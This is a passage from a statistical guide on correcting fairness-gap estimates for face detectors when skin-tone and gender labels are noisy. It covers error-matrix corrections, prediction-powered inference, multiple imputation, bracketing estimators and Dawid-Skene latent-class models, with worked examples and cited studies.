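A group defined by two labels is smaller than the group defined by either label alone, and both labels have to be right. Suppose half of the people in each skin-tone group are women, and the detector misses 30% of darker-skinned women and 10% of everyone else. Annotators make the same skin-tone errors as before and get gender right for 97% of people. The two kinds of error are independent of each other and of the detector's failures. Then only 65% of the people labelled as darker-skinned women actually are, and the measured failure rate for that label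 is 22.9% instead of 30%. The measured gap between darker- and lighter-skinned women is 12.7 points, while the true gap is 20 points.

Skin-tone errors cause most of this loss, even though the intersecting group depends on both skin tone and gender. Perfect gender labels would raise the share of correct labels only from 65% to 67%. An evaluator who can pay to improve only one label should therefore choose skin tone.

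The independence assumption may well be wrong. If annotators misjudge gender more often for darker-skinned women, some of the model's failures on these women will be counted as failures on darker-skinned men. The evaluator would then underestimate the problem for women and see a spurious one for men.

### Counts of representation

Some audits measure only how many people from each group appear in a dataset or in an image generator's output. Labelling mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in these counts only if they are equally numerous. The annotators in the example label 13.5% of people dark when the true share is 10%. If the true share were 1%, they would label 5.9% dark, nearly six times the true figure. If it were 30%, they would label 30.5% dark, which is almost right. Labelling errors therefore overstate a group's share most when the group is rarest, so a generator that almost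 never draws darker-skinned people can look only somewhat unbalanced.

These errors can also exaggerate a gap when an evaluator estimates it from the overall failure rates of different test sets. Suppose two test sets have 10% and 30% darker-skinned people, and the detector's overall failure rates on them are 11% and 13%. The failure rate rises by 2 points as the share of darker-skinned people rises by 20, which correctly implies a 10-point gap between darker-skinned people and others. With guessed labels, the measured shares are 13.5% and 30.5%, a difference of 17 points, while the overall failure rates stay the same because they don't depend on labels. The implied gap is now 11.8 points. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* describes this effect in health data, where errors unrelated to the outcome shrink associations among individuals but enlarge them in comparisons of whole populations.

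### When noisy skin tone looks like race

Random error in one label can also create a false finding about another. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with data from 345 volunteers at a biometrics laboratory in Maryland, 181 of whom identified as Black and 164 as White. On one day in May 2019, the laboratory photographed each volunteer with nine devices and took a colorimeter reading on each cheek. It also had photographs of the same people from the previous one to five years. Howard and colleagues used software to compute the average lightness (L*) of the facial skin in every photograph and compared it with the colorimeter readings.

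On average, a person's lightest and darkest photographs differed by 38 or 39 units of lightness, three times the 13-unit difference between the average Black and White volunteer. This comparison somewhat overstates the variation between photographs, because a range grows with the number of photographs and each person had about 18. The typical deviation from a person's own average was probably nearer 10 units, which is still large, especially as the laboratory took all the photographs under the same office lighting.

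| Source of the lightness value | Correlation with the colorimeter |
|---|---|
| Photographs from various cameras and dates | 0.45 |
| Photographs from one day, adjusted for the camera | 0.78 |
| One webcam, adjusted for a neutral grey background | 0.92 |

Adjusting for the camera brought the largest single improvement. Howard and colleagues conclude that nobody should estimate skin tone from uncontrolled or scraped images, but that a single camera and a grey background can replace a colorimeter.

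The volunteers also reported their own Fitzpatrick type, which was more closely related to race than to measured skin lightness. Race alone explained 72% of the variation in lightness, Fitzpatrick type explained 48%, and the two together explained 77%. Within each racial group, the rank correlation between type and lightness was 0.23, compared with 0.51 across all volunteers. So a gap between Fitzpatrick types could largely reflect a gap between Black and White people. Race would probably have predicted lightness less well if the study had included other groups, since Black and White Americans differ more in skin colour than most pairs of groups.

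Howard and colleagues then simulated an evaluation in which they knew the right answer. They made up a score for each volunteer, representing how well a face-recognition system matched two photographs of that person. The score depended on gender, age, colorimeter lightness and random noise, but not on race. They drew 1,000 random samples of the volunteers and used a standard statistical procedure on each to choose which of gender, age, lightness and race to keep as explanations of the score.

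With the colorimeter readings, the procedure kept lightness in 97.2% of the samples and race in 16.5%. The figure for race is expected, because this procedure minimises the Akaike information criterion, which keeps an irrelevant variable about 16% of the time. With lightness from the uncontrolled photographs, it kept race in 99.6% of the samples and lightness in 29.2%, and the estimated effect of lightness fell from 0.01 to 0.003. An evaluator would have concluded that the system treated people differently by race and that skin tone hardly mattered, although Howard and colleagues had built the scores to depend on skin tone and not on race.

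The regression attributes some of skin tone's effect to race because race carries information about skin tone that the noisy photographs have lost. Suppose the photographs of a Black and a White volunteer both give a lightness of 50. The Black volunteer's skin is probably darker than that and the White volunteer's lighter, since each photograph is unreliable and the groups' averages differ. Controlling for the photographed lightness doesn't remove this difference, so the regression attributes its effect to race. This happens even if the error in the photographs is unrelated to the score. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists as a common misperception the belief that error in a controlled variable can only weaken effects, and *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*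 makes the same point about nutrition research.

An evaluator who controls for guessed skin tone and still finds a gap between racial groups can't conclude that something other than skin tone causes it. Howard and colleagues advise choosing between race and skin tone before the analysis, or interpreting the selected model cautiously. When annotators label skin tone, the opposite mistake is also possible, because their choice of shade partly reflects perceived race. A model that fails on certain facial features, whatever the skin colour, could then appear to fail on dark skin.

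## Correcting the gap with a checked subset

An evaluator who knows how often each label is right can solve the mixture equations to get the true failure rates from the measured ones. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) points out that problems of fairness are largely intractable without any demographic information or assumptions. A checked subset supplies the information, and the correction methods differ mainly in how much the evaluator must also assume.

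### Solving the two equations

In the test set of 10,000 images, the detector missed 16.7% of the people labelled dark and 10.1% of those labelled light. Suppose the checked subset shows that 66.7% of the dark labels and 98.8% of the light labels are correct. If a and b are the true failure rates for darker- and lighter-skinned people, then:

0.167 = 0.667a + 0.333b

0.101 = 0.012a + 0.988b

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.066 = 0.655(a − b), so the gap is 10 points. Putting a = b + 0.10 back into the first equation gives 10% for b and 20% for a, which are the true rates.

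The same correction works on counts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which concerns language models that grade other models' answers, gives the formula for a single share. With s and t as the shares of darker- and lighter-skinned people whom annotators label correctly, it becomes:

true share = (labelled share + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Annotators labelled 13.5% of the people dark. With s at 0.90 and t at 0.95, the true share is 0.085/0.85, or 10%. That is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know how many darker-skinned people a dataset contains. To find the failure rate, the evaluator applies the formula again to the 1,100 people the detector missed. Annotators labelled 225 of them dark, so the formula gives 200 darker-skinned people. The failure rate is therefore 200 of the 1,000 darker-skinned people, or 20%.

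Epidemiologists developed this correction for studies of disease. Barron published it in 1977 as the matrix method, for errors unrelated to the outcome, and Greenland and Kleinbaum extended it in 1983 to errors related to the outcome, according to *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* (Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi, 2013). Nouri and colleagues illustrate it with a study of sudden infant death, in which mothers said in interviews whether they had taken antibiotics during pregnancy and medical records served as the reference. The uncorrected odds ratio was 1.12. Matrix corrections raised it to between 1.24 and 1.31, depending on the version and on whether they allowed the errors to be related to the deaths.

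### Correcting failures and successes separately

In the dim-photograph example, the detector misses 10% of each group, but the measured miss rates are 20.0% for the dark label and 8.4% for the light one. The error matrix is the same as before, so solving the same two equations gives 25.9% and 8.2%. The correction therefore widens the false gap from 11.6 points to 17.6.

The remedy is to build one error matrix for the people the detector missed and another for those it found. This requires calculating, from the checked subset, the share of people with darker skin for each combination of annotator label and detection result.

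| Label | Detector | People | Share with darker skin | Darker-skinned people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | missed | 270 | 33.3% | 90 |
| Light | missed | 730 | 1.4% | 10 |
| Dark | found | 1,080 | 75.0% | 810 |
| Light | found | 7,920 | 1.1% | 90 |

The detector missed 100 of the 1,000 darker-skinned people. The other 9,000 people have lighter skin, and it missed 900 of them. The failure rate is 10% for both groups, so the false gap is gone.

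Marshall proposed this version, the inverse matrix method, in 1990. Tang, Lyles and colleagues (2013) note in *Extended Matrix and Inverse Matrix Methods Utilizing Internal Validation Data* that it gives the maximum-likelihood estimate when only the group label contains errors and the evaluator has checked part of the same data. In *Matrix Methods for Estimating Odds Ratios with Misclassified Exposure Data*, Morrissey and Spiegelman (1999) found that it was always more efficient than the matrix method when errors were related to the outcome. In their data on sudden infant death, the relative efficiency was 0.99 for the inverse matrix method and 0.19 for the matrix method, so the matrix method would have needed about five times as much data for the same precision.

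A test for related error has to compare the share of each true group that annotators labelled correctly among the detector's failures with the same share among its successes. In the first example, annotators labelled 90% of one group and 95% of the other correctly, whether or not the detector found the person. In the dim-photograph example, they labelled as dark 20% of the lighter-skinned people the detector missed and 3.3% of those it found. Comparing how often the dark label is right among failures and successes is misleading, because the two figures differ even when the errors are unrelated. In the first example, 80% of the dark labels are correct among the people the detector missed but only 64% among those it found, because a larger share of the missed people have darker skin.

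Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives a real example in which the simple correction made an estimate worse. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not, and Farahat compared pay between the two groups, using the employers' own entries as a first reference. In the tenth of the data where remote work was most common, remote jobs paid about 5% more according to the employers' entries, but about 4% less according to the model's labels. Dividing by p + q − 1, which was 0.67 there, changes the model-based estimate to about 5% less, further from the employers' figure. The model tended to catch remote jobs whose advertisements were short and said "remote" near the top, and to miss those that mentioned it once in a long text. Long advertisements were usually for better-paid jobs.

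Checking only the advertisements labelled remote would not have revealed this, since about 95% of those labels were right according to the text. The language model had left 55% of the remote jobs in the other group. Similarly, an evaluator of a face detector needs to check light labels as well as dark ones, even though nearly all the light labels are right.

### Enough failures in the checked subset

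Separate correction works only if the checked subset contains enough of the model's failures. In the dim-photograph example, a random sample of 500 people would include about 50 whom the detector missed, and only 13 or 14 of those would have a dark label. The corrected gap would then be uncertain by about 7.6 points either way. Checking 125 people from each of the four combinations in the table instead, still 500 in total, would reduce that uncertainty to about 3.4 points.

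Some combinations may show no errors in the checked subset, but that doesn't prove they have none. Farahat suggests a "rule of three" for planning further checks: if n checked labels are all correct, the error rate could still be as high as 3/n. Suppose we check 125 people who were labelled light and found by the detector, and all of them have lighter skin. Up to 2.4% of the 7,920 people in that combination, or about 190, could still have darker skin. That is a large number for a test set with only 1,000 darker-skinned people.

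Like annotators, the people who supply reference labels should not know how the model performed. In Farahat's study, a person judged whether jobs were remote, and the relationship between their answers and salary was about three times as steep when they could see the salary as when it was hidden. Farahat calls the difference suggestive rather than conclusive.

### The price in precision

Suppose the evaluator in the first example checks 200 dark labels and finds 66.7% correct. By chance, the share correct among all dark labels could be about 6.5 points higher or lower than in this sample. Even if the evaluator knows every other number exactly, the corrected gap would be 9.1 points if the true share is 73.2%, and 11.1 points if it is 60.1%.

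The number of failures also depends partly on chance, because the 10,000 images are a sample of those the detector will be used on. The measured gap of 6.6 points therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 2.1 points. Dividing by 0.655 corrects the gap to 10 points but also widens the margin to 3.2. Including the uncertainty in p and q widens it to 3.3.

The uncorrected interval, from 4.5 to 8.7 points, is narrower but doesn't contain the true gap. A larger test set would only narrow it further around the wrong number. Farahat drew 200 samples from the LinkedIn data, each as large as the original, and the usual 95% interval based on the language model's labels never contained the true value.

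The stretching gets worse as p + q approaches 1. In the next table, the annotators have the same error rates throughout, the true gap is always 10 points, and the evaluator knows p and q exactly.

| Darker-skinned people among 10,000 | p + q − 1 | Measured gap, in points | Corrected gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.85 | 8.5 ± 1.4 | 10 ± 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 6.6 ± 2.1 | 10 ± 3.2 |
| 500 | 0.48 | 4.8 ± 2.4 | 10 ± 4.9 |
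| 100 | 0.15 | 1.5 ± 2.7 | 10 ± 17.4 |

With 100 darker-skinned people, the corrected gap is nearly worthless. The correction divides by zero when p + q = 1. The matrix method has the same weakness when s + t is near 1, and Nouri and colleagues warn that it can produce negative numbers of people when s + t is below 1. Separate correction doesn't involve this division. If the guesses are useless, it is about as imprecise as the checked subset alone.

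The easiest way to get an interval that includes every source of chance is the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by resampling the data:

1. Draw 10,000 images at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the checked subset, keeping the original number of images for each combination of label and result.
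3. Recalculate the error matrices and the corrected gap.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the corrected gaps.

Resampling only the test set treats the error matrices as exact and makes the interval too narrow. If the test set has several images of each person, the evaluator should resample people instead of images, because mistakes about one person tend to recur across that person's images. An interval that runs from a large negative gap to a large positive one usually means p + q came close to 1 in some resamples.

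### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation treats the reference label as missing for everyone outside the checked subset and fills it in several times at random. For group labels it works like this:

1. In the checked subset, fit a statistical model that predicts the reference label from everything known about all the images, including the guess and whether the detector failed.
2. For each unchecked person, draw a label at random with the predicted probability. In the dim-photograph example, someone labelled dark whom the detector missed has a one-in-three chance of getting "darker-skinned".
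3. Calculate the gap from the completed data.
4. Repeat the first three steps perhaps 20 times, varying the statistical model each time to reflect its own uncertainty.
5. Average the gaps. The variance of the result is the average variance within the completed datasets plus slightly more than the variance between them.

The prediction of skin tone has to use the outcome as well as the annotator's guess, as *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* specifies, even though this looks circular. If an evaluator used the guess alone, everyone labelled dark would have a two-in-three chance of being assigned "darker-skinned", whether or not the detector missed them. In the first example, the gap would then be 5.6 points, which is worse than the 6.6 measured without correction. In the dim-photograph example, it would be 9.8 points instead of zero.

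If the prediction uses only the guess and the outcome, multiple imputation gives about the same answer as separate correction. It is more useful when other information, such as the lighting or how far the annotators disagreed, helps predict the label. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) calls it an excellent choice for health records with a checked sample, but warns that a small sample may not support an accurate prediction model, which then fills in labels for many people. The intervals from multiple imputation can also be too narrow. In some experiments by Proctor and colleagues, 95% intervals contained the true value less than 80% of the time.

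### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the guesses to get a precise but biased estimate and the checked subset to measure the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it under that name in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, for data in which a program predicts the missing values. The method's intervals are valid however bad the predictions are, so the guesses can also come from annotators.

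Much of the early work tested the method on guessed outcomes, but a group label is a covariate, a variable that the evaluator uses to explain the outcome. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers this case with an estimator that needs only three calculations of the gap.

Suppose the evaluator has checked a random 1,000 of the 10,000 people. Among the other 9,000, the guessed labels give a gap of 6.6 points. Among the 1,000 checked people, the guessed labels give a gap of 9.0 and the reference labels give 12.9, so the guessed labels understate the gap by 3.9 points. Adding 3.9 to 6.6 gives a corrected gap of 10.5. The checked people happened to have an unusually large gap, but this raised both of their figures, so it mostly cancelled out in the difference between them.

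The method does not depend on why the guesses are wrong. In the dim-photograph example, the guesses might give a gap of 11.6 points among the unchecked people and 13.0 among the checked people, for whom the reference labels give 1.2. The guesses then overstate the gap among the checked people by 11.8 points, and subtracting this from 11.6 gives a corrected gap of −0.2 points.

Later versions add a weight, λ, that sets how much the guesses count:

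corrected gap = λ × guessed gap (unchecked) + reference gap (checked) − λ × guessed gap (checked)

Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, while setting it to 0 ignores the guesses and uses only the checked subset. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that, for an average, the result is unbiased at any fixed λ even if the guesses are biased, so the evaluator can choose the value that gives the narrowest interval. For the first example, with 1,000 people checked at random, the methods compare as follows.

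| Method | Expected gap, in points | 95% margin | What it assumes about labelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.6 | ± 2.1 | there are none |
| One error matrix | 10 | ± 3.4 | unrelated to the detector's failures |
| Separate matrices for failures and successes | 10 | ± 5.2 | nothing |
| Prediction-powered, with the best λ | 10 | ± 5.2 | nothing |
| Checked subset alone | 10 | ± 8.1 | nothing |

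A single error matrix gives the narrowest interval around the right answer, but only because the errors in this example are unrelated. An evaluator rarely knows that beforehand, so one of the two methods that don't assume it is safer. Prediction-powered inference is easier to extend to a regression with several variables. If the checked subset contains extra failures, each checked person needs a weight, as when building an error matrix.

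Kluger and colleagues tested their version on a real group label, among other data. They used census records of 200,227 Californians to estimate how income varies with age and disability. In each of 500 simulations they drew about 6,000 people, kept the recorded disability status of about 1,000 and used a program's guesses for the rest. Across their seven experiments, uncorrected estimates were sometimes wrong by a third or more, and they were not always too small. The corrected estimates centred on the right values and had narrower intervals than estimates from the checked subset alone.

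Recent fairness papers use parts of this approach. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) deals with the reverse problem, where the evaluator knows everyone's group but has the correct answers for only a few cases. In audits of health records and medical images, filling in the missing answers cut the variance by about half, which makes intervals about 30% narrower. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) uses an error matrix to explain how guessed race distorts tests for discrimination, but doesn't correct the results.

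### When the checked subset is enough

Guesses add little when the evaluator has already checked much of the data. Kluger and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, where the checked subset is a random sample. If π is the share of people checked and r is the correlation between what the guessed and reference labels contribute to the estimate, the best λ multiplies the variance from the checked subset alone by:

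1 − (1 − π)r²

In the first example, r is about 0.8 and π is 0.1, so the variance falls by 58%. If the evaluator had checked half of the people and r were only 0.5, the variance would fall by 12.5% and the interval would be 6% narrower. Many evaluators would reasonably skip the correction in that case and report the result from the checked subset. When everyone has a reference label, the guesses add nothing, and Tang and colleagues advise using only reference labels if they are affordable compared with guesses.

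With very few checked people, the correction can make the estimate worse, because the evaluator must estimate the best λ from the same small sample. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out when this happens for an average. If the data follow a bell curve, avoiding this harm requires a correlation between guesses and reference values of at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of people checked. That is 0.35 for 10 people and 0.14 for 50, so reasonably good guesses usually meet the threshold. The rule is only a rough guide for gaps between groups, since failures are yes-or-no events and a random check of 50 people would include about five with darker skin.

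Before checking any labels, an evaluator can work out how many reference labels to collect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for this.

### Borrowed error matrices

Evaluators may want to take an error matrix from a published study to avoid paying for reference labels. This assumes that annotators make the same errors in both datasets. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* considers such an assumption plausible when the checked people are a random sample of the study itself. Tang and colleagues recommend checking part of one's own data mainly to avoid having to assume that errors match across datasets.

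Differences in group shares are the easiest to handle. Suppose the published study used annotators with the same error rates on a dataset with equal numbers of darker- and lighter-skinned people. In that dataset, 95% of dark labels and 90% of light labels would be correct, so p + q − 1 would be 0.85. Dividing the measured gap of 6.6 points by 0.85 gives 7.7 points instead of 10.

The evaluator should instead take s and t, the shares of each group that annotators label correctly, from the checked data and calculate p and q from the share of dark labels in the new test set. This recovers the full 10 points in the example. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a study of language models as graders, supports this approach. When the share of good answers differed between the checked data and the test data, correction with s and t was within 0.007 of the truth on average, while the study's own method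 was off by as much as 0.14.

But s and t also change with the camera and the annotators. A rater in the New York hospital study chose lighter shades when using white-light photographs, and annotators in India and the United States sometimes disagreed by two shades about the same person. The next table shows what happens if annotators label 5% of lighter-skinned people as dark but the borrowed figure is different.

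| Borrowed share of lighter-skinned people labelled dark | Estimated number of darker-skinned people | Corrected gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,207 | 8.3 |
| 5% (correct) | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 438 | 22.9 |
| 14% | −66 | none |

A borrowed figure that is five points too high more than doubles the gap. The evaluator can tell that 14% is wrong because it implies a negative number of people in the test set, but nothing in the guessed labels shows that 10% is wrong.

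A borrowed matrix also can't show whether annotators mislabel the faces this model misses. Even a separate matrix for failures may not help if it comes from an older version of the model, since the new version may fail on different images. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a language model grades successive versions of an AI agent. Correcting with the grader's error rates on the old version removes the shrinkage caused by unrelated errors, but it also enlarges the related part of the error by dividing it by a number below 1. The correction can therefore worsen comparisons between versions of nearly equal quality.

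*Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) cites evidence that error rates below 1% can still bias results substantially, and offers a correction for researchers who lack a large checked sample. The correction needs only the error rates, which may come from outside data. But according to Farahat, it also assumes that the errors are almost unrelated to the outcome, and in the LinkedIn data about two thirds of the bias came from such a relation. An evaluator who can reach even a few hundred people in the test set will usually learn more by asking them their group, starting with those on whom the model failed.

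## Estimating the gap when few or no labels can be checked

An evaluator who cannot contact the people in the photographs may have no reference labels, or only a few dozen. The annotators' votes are then the main evidence about who belongs to which group. The evaluator can still estimate the gap from these votes, but only by making an assumption about the errors annotators make. A weaker assumption usually leaves a wider range of possible answers.

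### Vote shares as probabilities

If three of five annotators label a face dark, an evaluator might give that person a 60% chance of having darker skin, though that estimate may be wrong. The evaluator can then assign each person to the more likely group, which is majority voting, or count this person as 0.6 of a darker-skinned person and 0.4 of a lighter-skinned one.

*Fairness Under Unawareness*, by Chen, Kallus and colleagues, compares the two approaches for loan decisions, with probabilities taken from the racial make-up of each applicant's neighbourhood. The thresholded estimator puts everyone whose probability for a group exceeds a cut-off into that group, drops anyone who doesn't exceed it for either group, and compares approval rates as usual. The weighted estimator keeps everybody:

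rate for a group = sum of (probability × outcome) / sum of probabilities

The outcome is 1 for an approved loan and 0 for a refusal. For the face detector, it would be 1 for a missed face and 0 for a found one.

Suppose a rich and a poor neighbourhood have 100 applicants each. The advantaged group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, so a 50% cut-off assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to the advantaged group and everyone in the poor one to the disadvantaged group. The first two lending policies in the table come from *Fairness Under Unawareness*, and the third reverses the second.

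| Approval rates (advantaged / disadvantaged group) | True gap, in points | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area 100% / 100%, poor area 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich area 70% / 80%, poor area 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Rich area 80% / 70%, poor area 30% / 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

Thresholding overstates the gap under all three policies because it compares the two neighbourhoods instead of the two groups. Weighting gives the exact gap under the first policy, where neighbours get the same treatment whatever their group. Under the other two, it understates the gap because it averages neighbours who were treated differently.

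In general, the error in a group's weighted rate is minus the average covariance between membership and outcome among people with the same probability of membership, divided by the group's share of the population. Weighting therefore understates the gap if the advantaged group still does better among people with the same probability, and overstates it if that group does worse. Thresholding can err because the people wrongly included in a group differ from its real members, and because the members left out differ from those kept in. These two errors can have opposite signs, so the total is hard to predict.

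Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and a higher cut-off generally made this worse. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. Weighting understated the same gaps, because most people lived in areas where White applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding could overstate or understate the gap, and weighting understated it only slightly.

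Someone evaluating a face detector may repeat the thresholding mistake if they drop every image without a near-unanimous vote on skin tone. The gap could then look too large, because the people left in the dark-skinned group will tend to be those with the darkest skin.

Assigning everyone to their most likely group also distorts counts. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, cites a study of North Carolina voter records by Dong and colleagues, in which a commercial file undercounted African-American voters by 28.2 points. Dong and colleagues traced 11.9 of those points to the assignment step rather than to faulty probabilities.

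### What a vote share measures

Both estimators need calibrated probabilities, meaning that 60% of the people given a 60% probability of belonging to the group do belong to it. A vote share is instead the fraction of annotators who think a person belongs to the group.

In the earlier test set of 10,000 people, 1,000 have darker skin, and the true gap is 10 points, but one annotator's labels give 6.6. Five annotators could label each image instead. If each calls 90% of the darker-skinned people and 5% of the others dark, and their mistakes are independent, then 88% of the people with three dark votes out of five have darker skin, compared with only 4% of those with two.

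Using the raw, uncalibrated vote shares as weights is equivalent to counting every vote as a separate labelled person, so the estimated gap here is 6.6 points on average, the same as with one annotator. A simple majority vote among the five annotators gives 9.9 points, because most of their independent mistakes cancel.

Shared mistakes cause the opposite problem, because they can lead the evaluator to treat a wrong label as certain. If annotators share a bias, as Cook and colleagues' raters did, all five may vote "dark" for someone a colorimeter would put in the lighter group.

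An evaluator can use a small checked subset to correct the probabilities. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, suggest fitting a regression of the true group on the probability and using its predictions instead. A straight line would fit the jump from 4% to 88% badly. Five annotators can produce only six different vote counts, so an evaluator with enough reference labels can estimate the share of darker-skinned people at each count directly. Without any reference labels, the evaluator can't tell whether the probabilities are calibrated.

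### A bracket around the true gap

Elzayn and colleagues use calibrated probabilities to calculate two estimates of the gap, which under certain conditions lie on either side of the true value. The first is the weighted estimate, and the second is the slope of a straight line fitted to failure (1 or 0) against the probability of belonging to the group. The slope is the predicted difference in failure rate between a probability of 0 and a probability of 1.

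With one annotator per image, the calibrated probability of having darker skin is 66.7% for everyone labelled dark and 1.2% for everyone labelled light. The weighted gap is 5.6 points. The slope is the 6.6-point difference between the labels divided by the difference in probability, 0.655, which is 10 points. Elzayn and colleagues prove how each figure relates to the truth:

weighted gap = true gap − C₁ / (g(1 − g))

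slope = true gap + C₂ / V

Here g is the share of darker-skinned people and V is the variance of the probabilities. C₁ is the average covariance between failure and true group among people with the same probability. It is positive if, among people with the same votes, the detector more often misses those who really have darker skin. C₂ is the average covariance between failure and probability within each true group. It is positive if, among people with the same reference label, the detector more often misses those who look darker to annotators.

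If C₁ and C₂ are both positive, the true gap is above the weighted estimate and below the slope. If both are negative, it is below the weighted estimate and above the slope. If their signs differ, the two estimates are either both too high or both too low, so the true gap is not between them.

When labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's failures, C₂ is zero and the slope equals the true gap, as it does here. Kurbucz extends this case to several groups, using a regression that can also control for other variables, and measures how much replacing probabilities with the most likely label distorts the results. In the main simulation, the resulting 95% interval was 39% narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1% of the time. With several groups, some comparisons were distorted much more than others.

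The dim-photograph example shows why the conditions matter. The true gap is zero, but the weighted estimate is 9.8 points and the slope is 17.6, so the bracket misses the truth. A random check of 500 people would probably reveal the problem. It would include about 45 darker-skinned people labelled dark, of whom the detector missed four or five, and about 22 lighter-skinned people labelled dark, of whom it missed nine. Among people labelled dark, the detector misses lighter-skinned people more often, so C₁ is negative. C₂ is positive because the detector misses 40% of the lighter-skinned people labelled dark but only 8.4% of those labelled light.

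Small samples sometimes give the covariance the wrong sign. This matters little when the covariance is close to zero, since the figure that depends on it is then close to the true gap. The exception is the slope when votes are only weakly related to group membership, because V is then tiny and dividing by it magnifies even a small covariance.

Elzayn and colleagues tried the method on models that predicted who voted in the 2016 US election. They used records from six southern states, where voters had stated their race, and estimated each person's probability of being Black from name and address. For each state they took 150,000 people and checked the two conditions on 1,500 of them. They measured three kinds of gap between Black and other voters. The true gap always fell within the bracket once they allowed for sampling error, and the bracket almost always showed which group was worse off.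 The probabilities were not perfectly calibrated, so the method tolerates some error in them. It also worked on criminal-justice records, though that test included only 1,226 people and had reference labels for half of them.

An evaluator with 1,500 reference labels could also correct the gap directly. In the detector example, sampling error widens the bracket from 5.6–10 points to about 3.8–13.2, even if the probabilities are known exactly. Separate error matrices built from 1,000 random checks give 4.8–15.2, which is not much wider and requires no condition on the covariances. The bracket is most useful when the checked subset is too small for a precise correction but large enough to show the signs of the two covariances.

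### Inferring error rates from disagreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often each observer made mistakes in patient records without knowing the right answers. Their method belongs to a family called latent-class models, in which the true group is a hidden variable that explains why annotators agree. For group labels, it works like this:

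1. Give each person a provisional group by majority vote.
2. Treat those groups as correct, and calculate the group sizes and each annotator's error matrix.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability that each person belongs to each group, so that votes from accurate annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

If the annotators make mistakes independently, the evaluator can estimate their error rates from how often they disagree. With three annotators like those above, about 730 of the 10,000 people would get three dark votes, 307 would get two, 1,245 would get one and 7,717 would get none. If the three are equally accurate, only one set of group sizes and error rates produces those counts, apart from the same set with the group names swapped. The evaluator can therefore work out that 1,000 people are darker-skinned, find both error rates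 and correct the gap to 10 points, without asking anyone. Two annotators would not be enough, because their votes give only two independent counts for three unknowns.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) states that the method beats majority voting when annotators have different error patterns. The guide also describes an extension, GLAD, which assigns a difficulty to each item as well as an ability to each annotator.

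The weak point is the assumption that annotators make mistakes independently of each other once the true group is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and acknowledges that it simplifies reality. Suppose 450 of the lighter-skinned people stand in shadow and look dark to every annotator, while the annotators label everyone else as before. The method then estimates about 1,440 darker-skinned people instead of 1,000. It also estimates that annotators mislabel 5% of lighter-skinned people, when they actually mislabel nearly 10%. Even if the detector misses the people in shadow no more often than other lighter-skinned people, correcting with these estimated error rates gives a gap of 6.6 points instead of 10.

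Medical researchers often face this problem, because they have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) shows that, with two categories, Dawid and Skene's model is the same as the standard latent-class model for diagnostic tests. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 patients taking five tests, four of which could make related mistakes. When the mistakes were related, models that assumed independence gave biased estimates of the error rates, and their 95% intervals contained the true values too rarely. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for related mistakes even if researchers are unsure that they exist, since doing so reduces precision only slightly.

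That advice is harder to follow with annotators. In the simulation, the fifth test was of a different kind, and its errors were independent of those of the other four. Annotators all look at the same photograph, so there is usually no equivalent of the fifth test. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that researchers should ideally use knowledge of how tests work to decide which ones are related. By that standard, an evaluator should expect from the start that annotators' mistakes will be related.

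Skin tone is also difficult because it is continuous. Even in perfect light, annotators' mistakes cluster on the same people, those near the boundary between groups. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining scores from several language models, shows that Dawid and Skene's model is misspecified when the underlying quality is continuous. The model's estimates then converge on the best-fitting set of classes, which may not be the true ones, no matter how many items there are.

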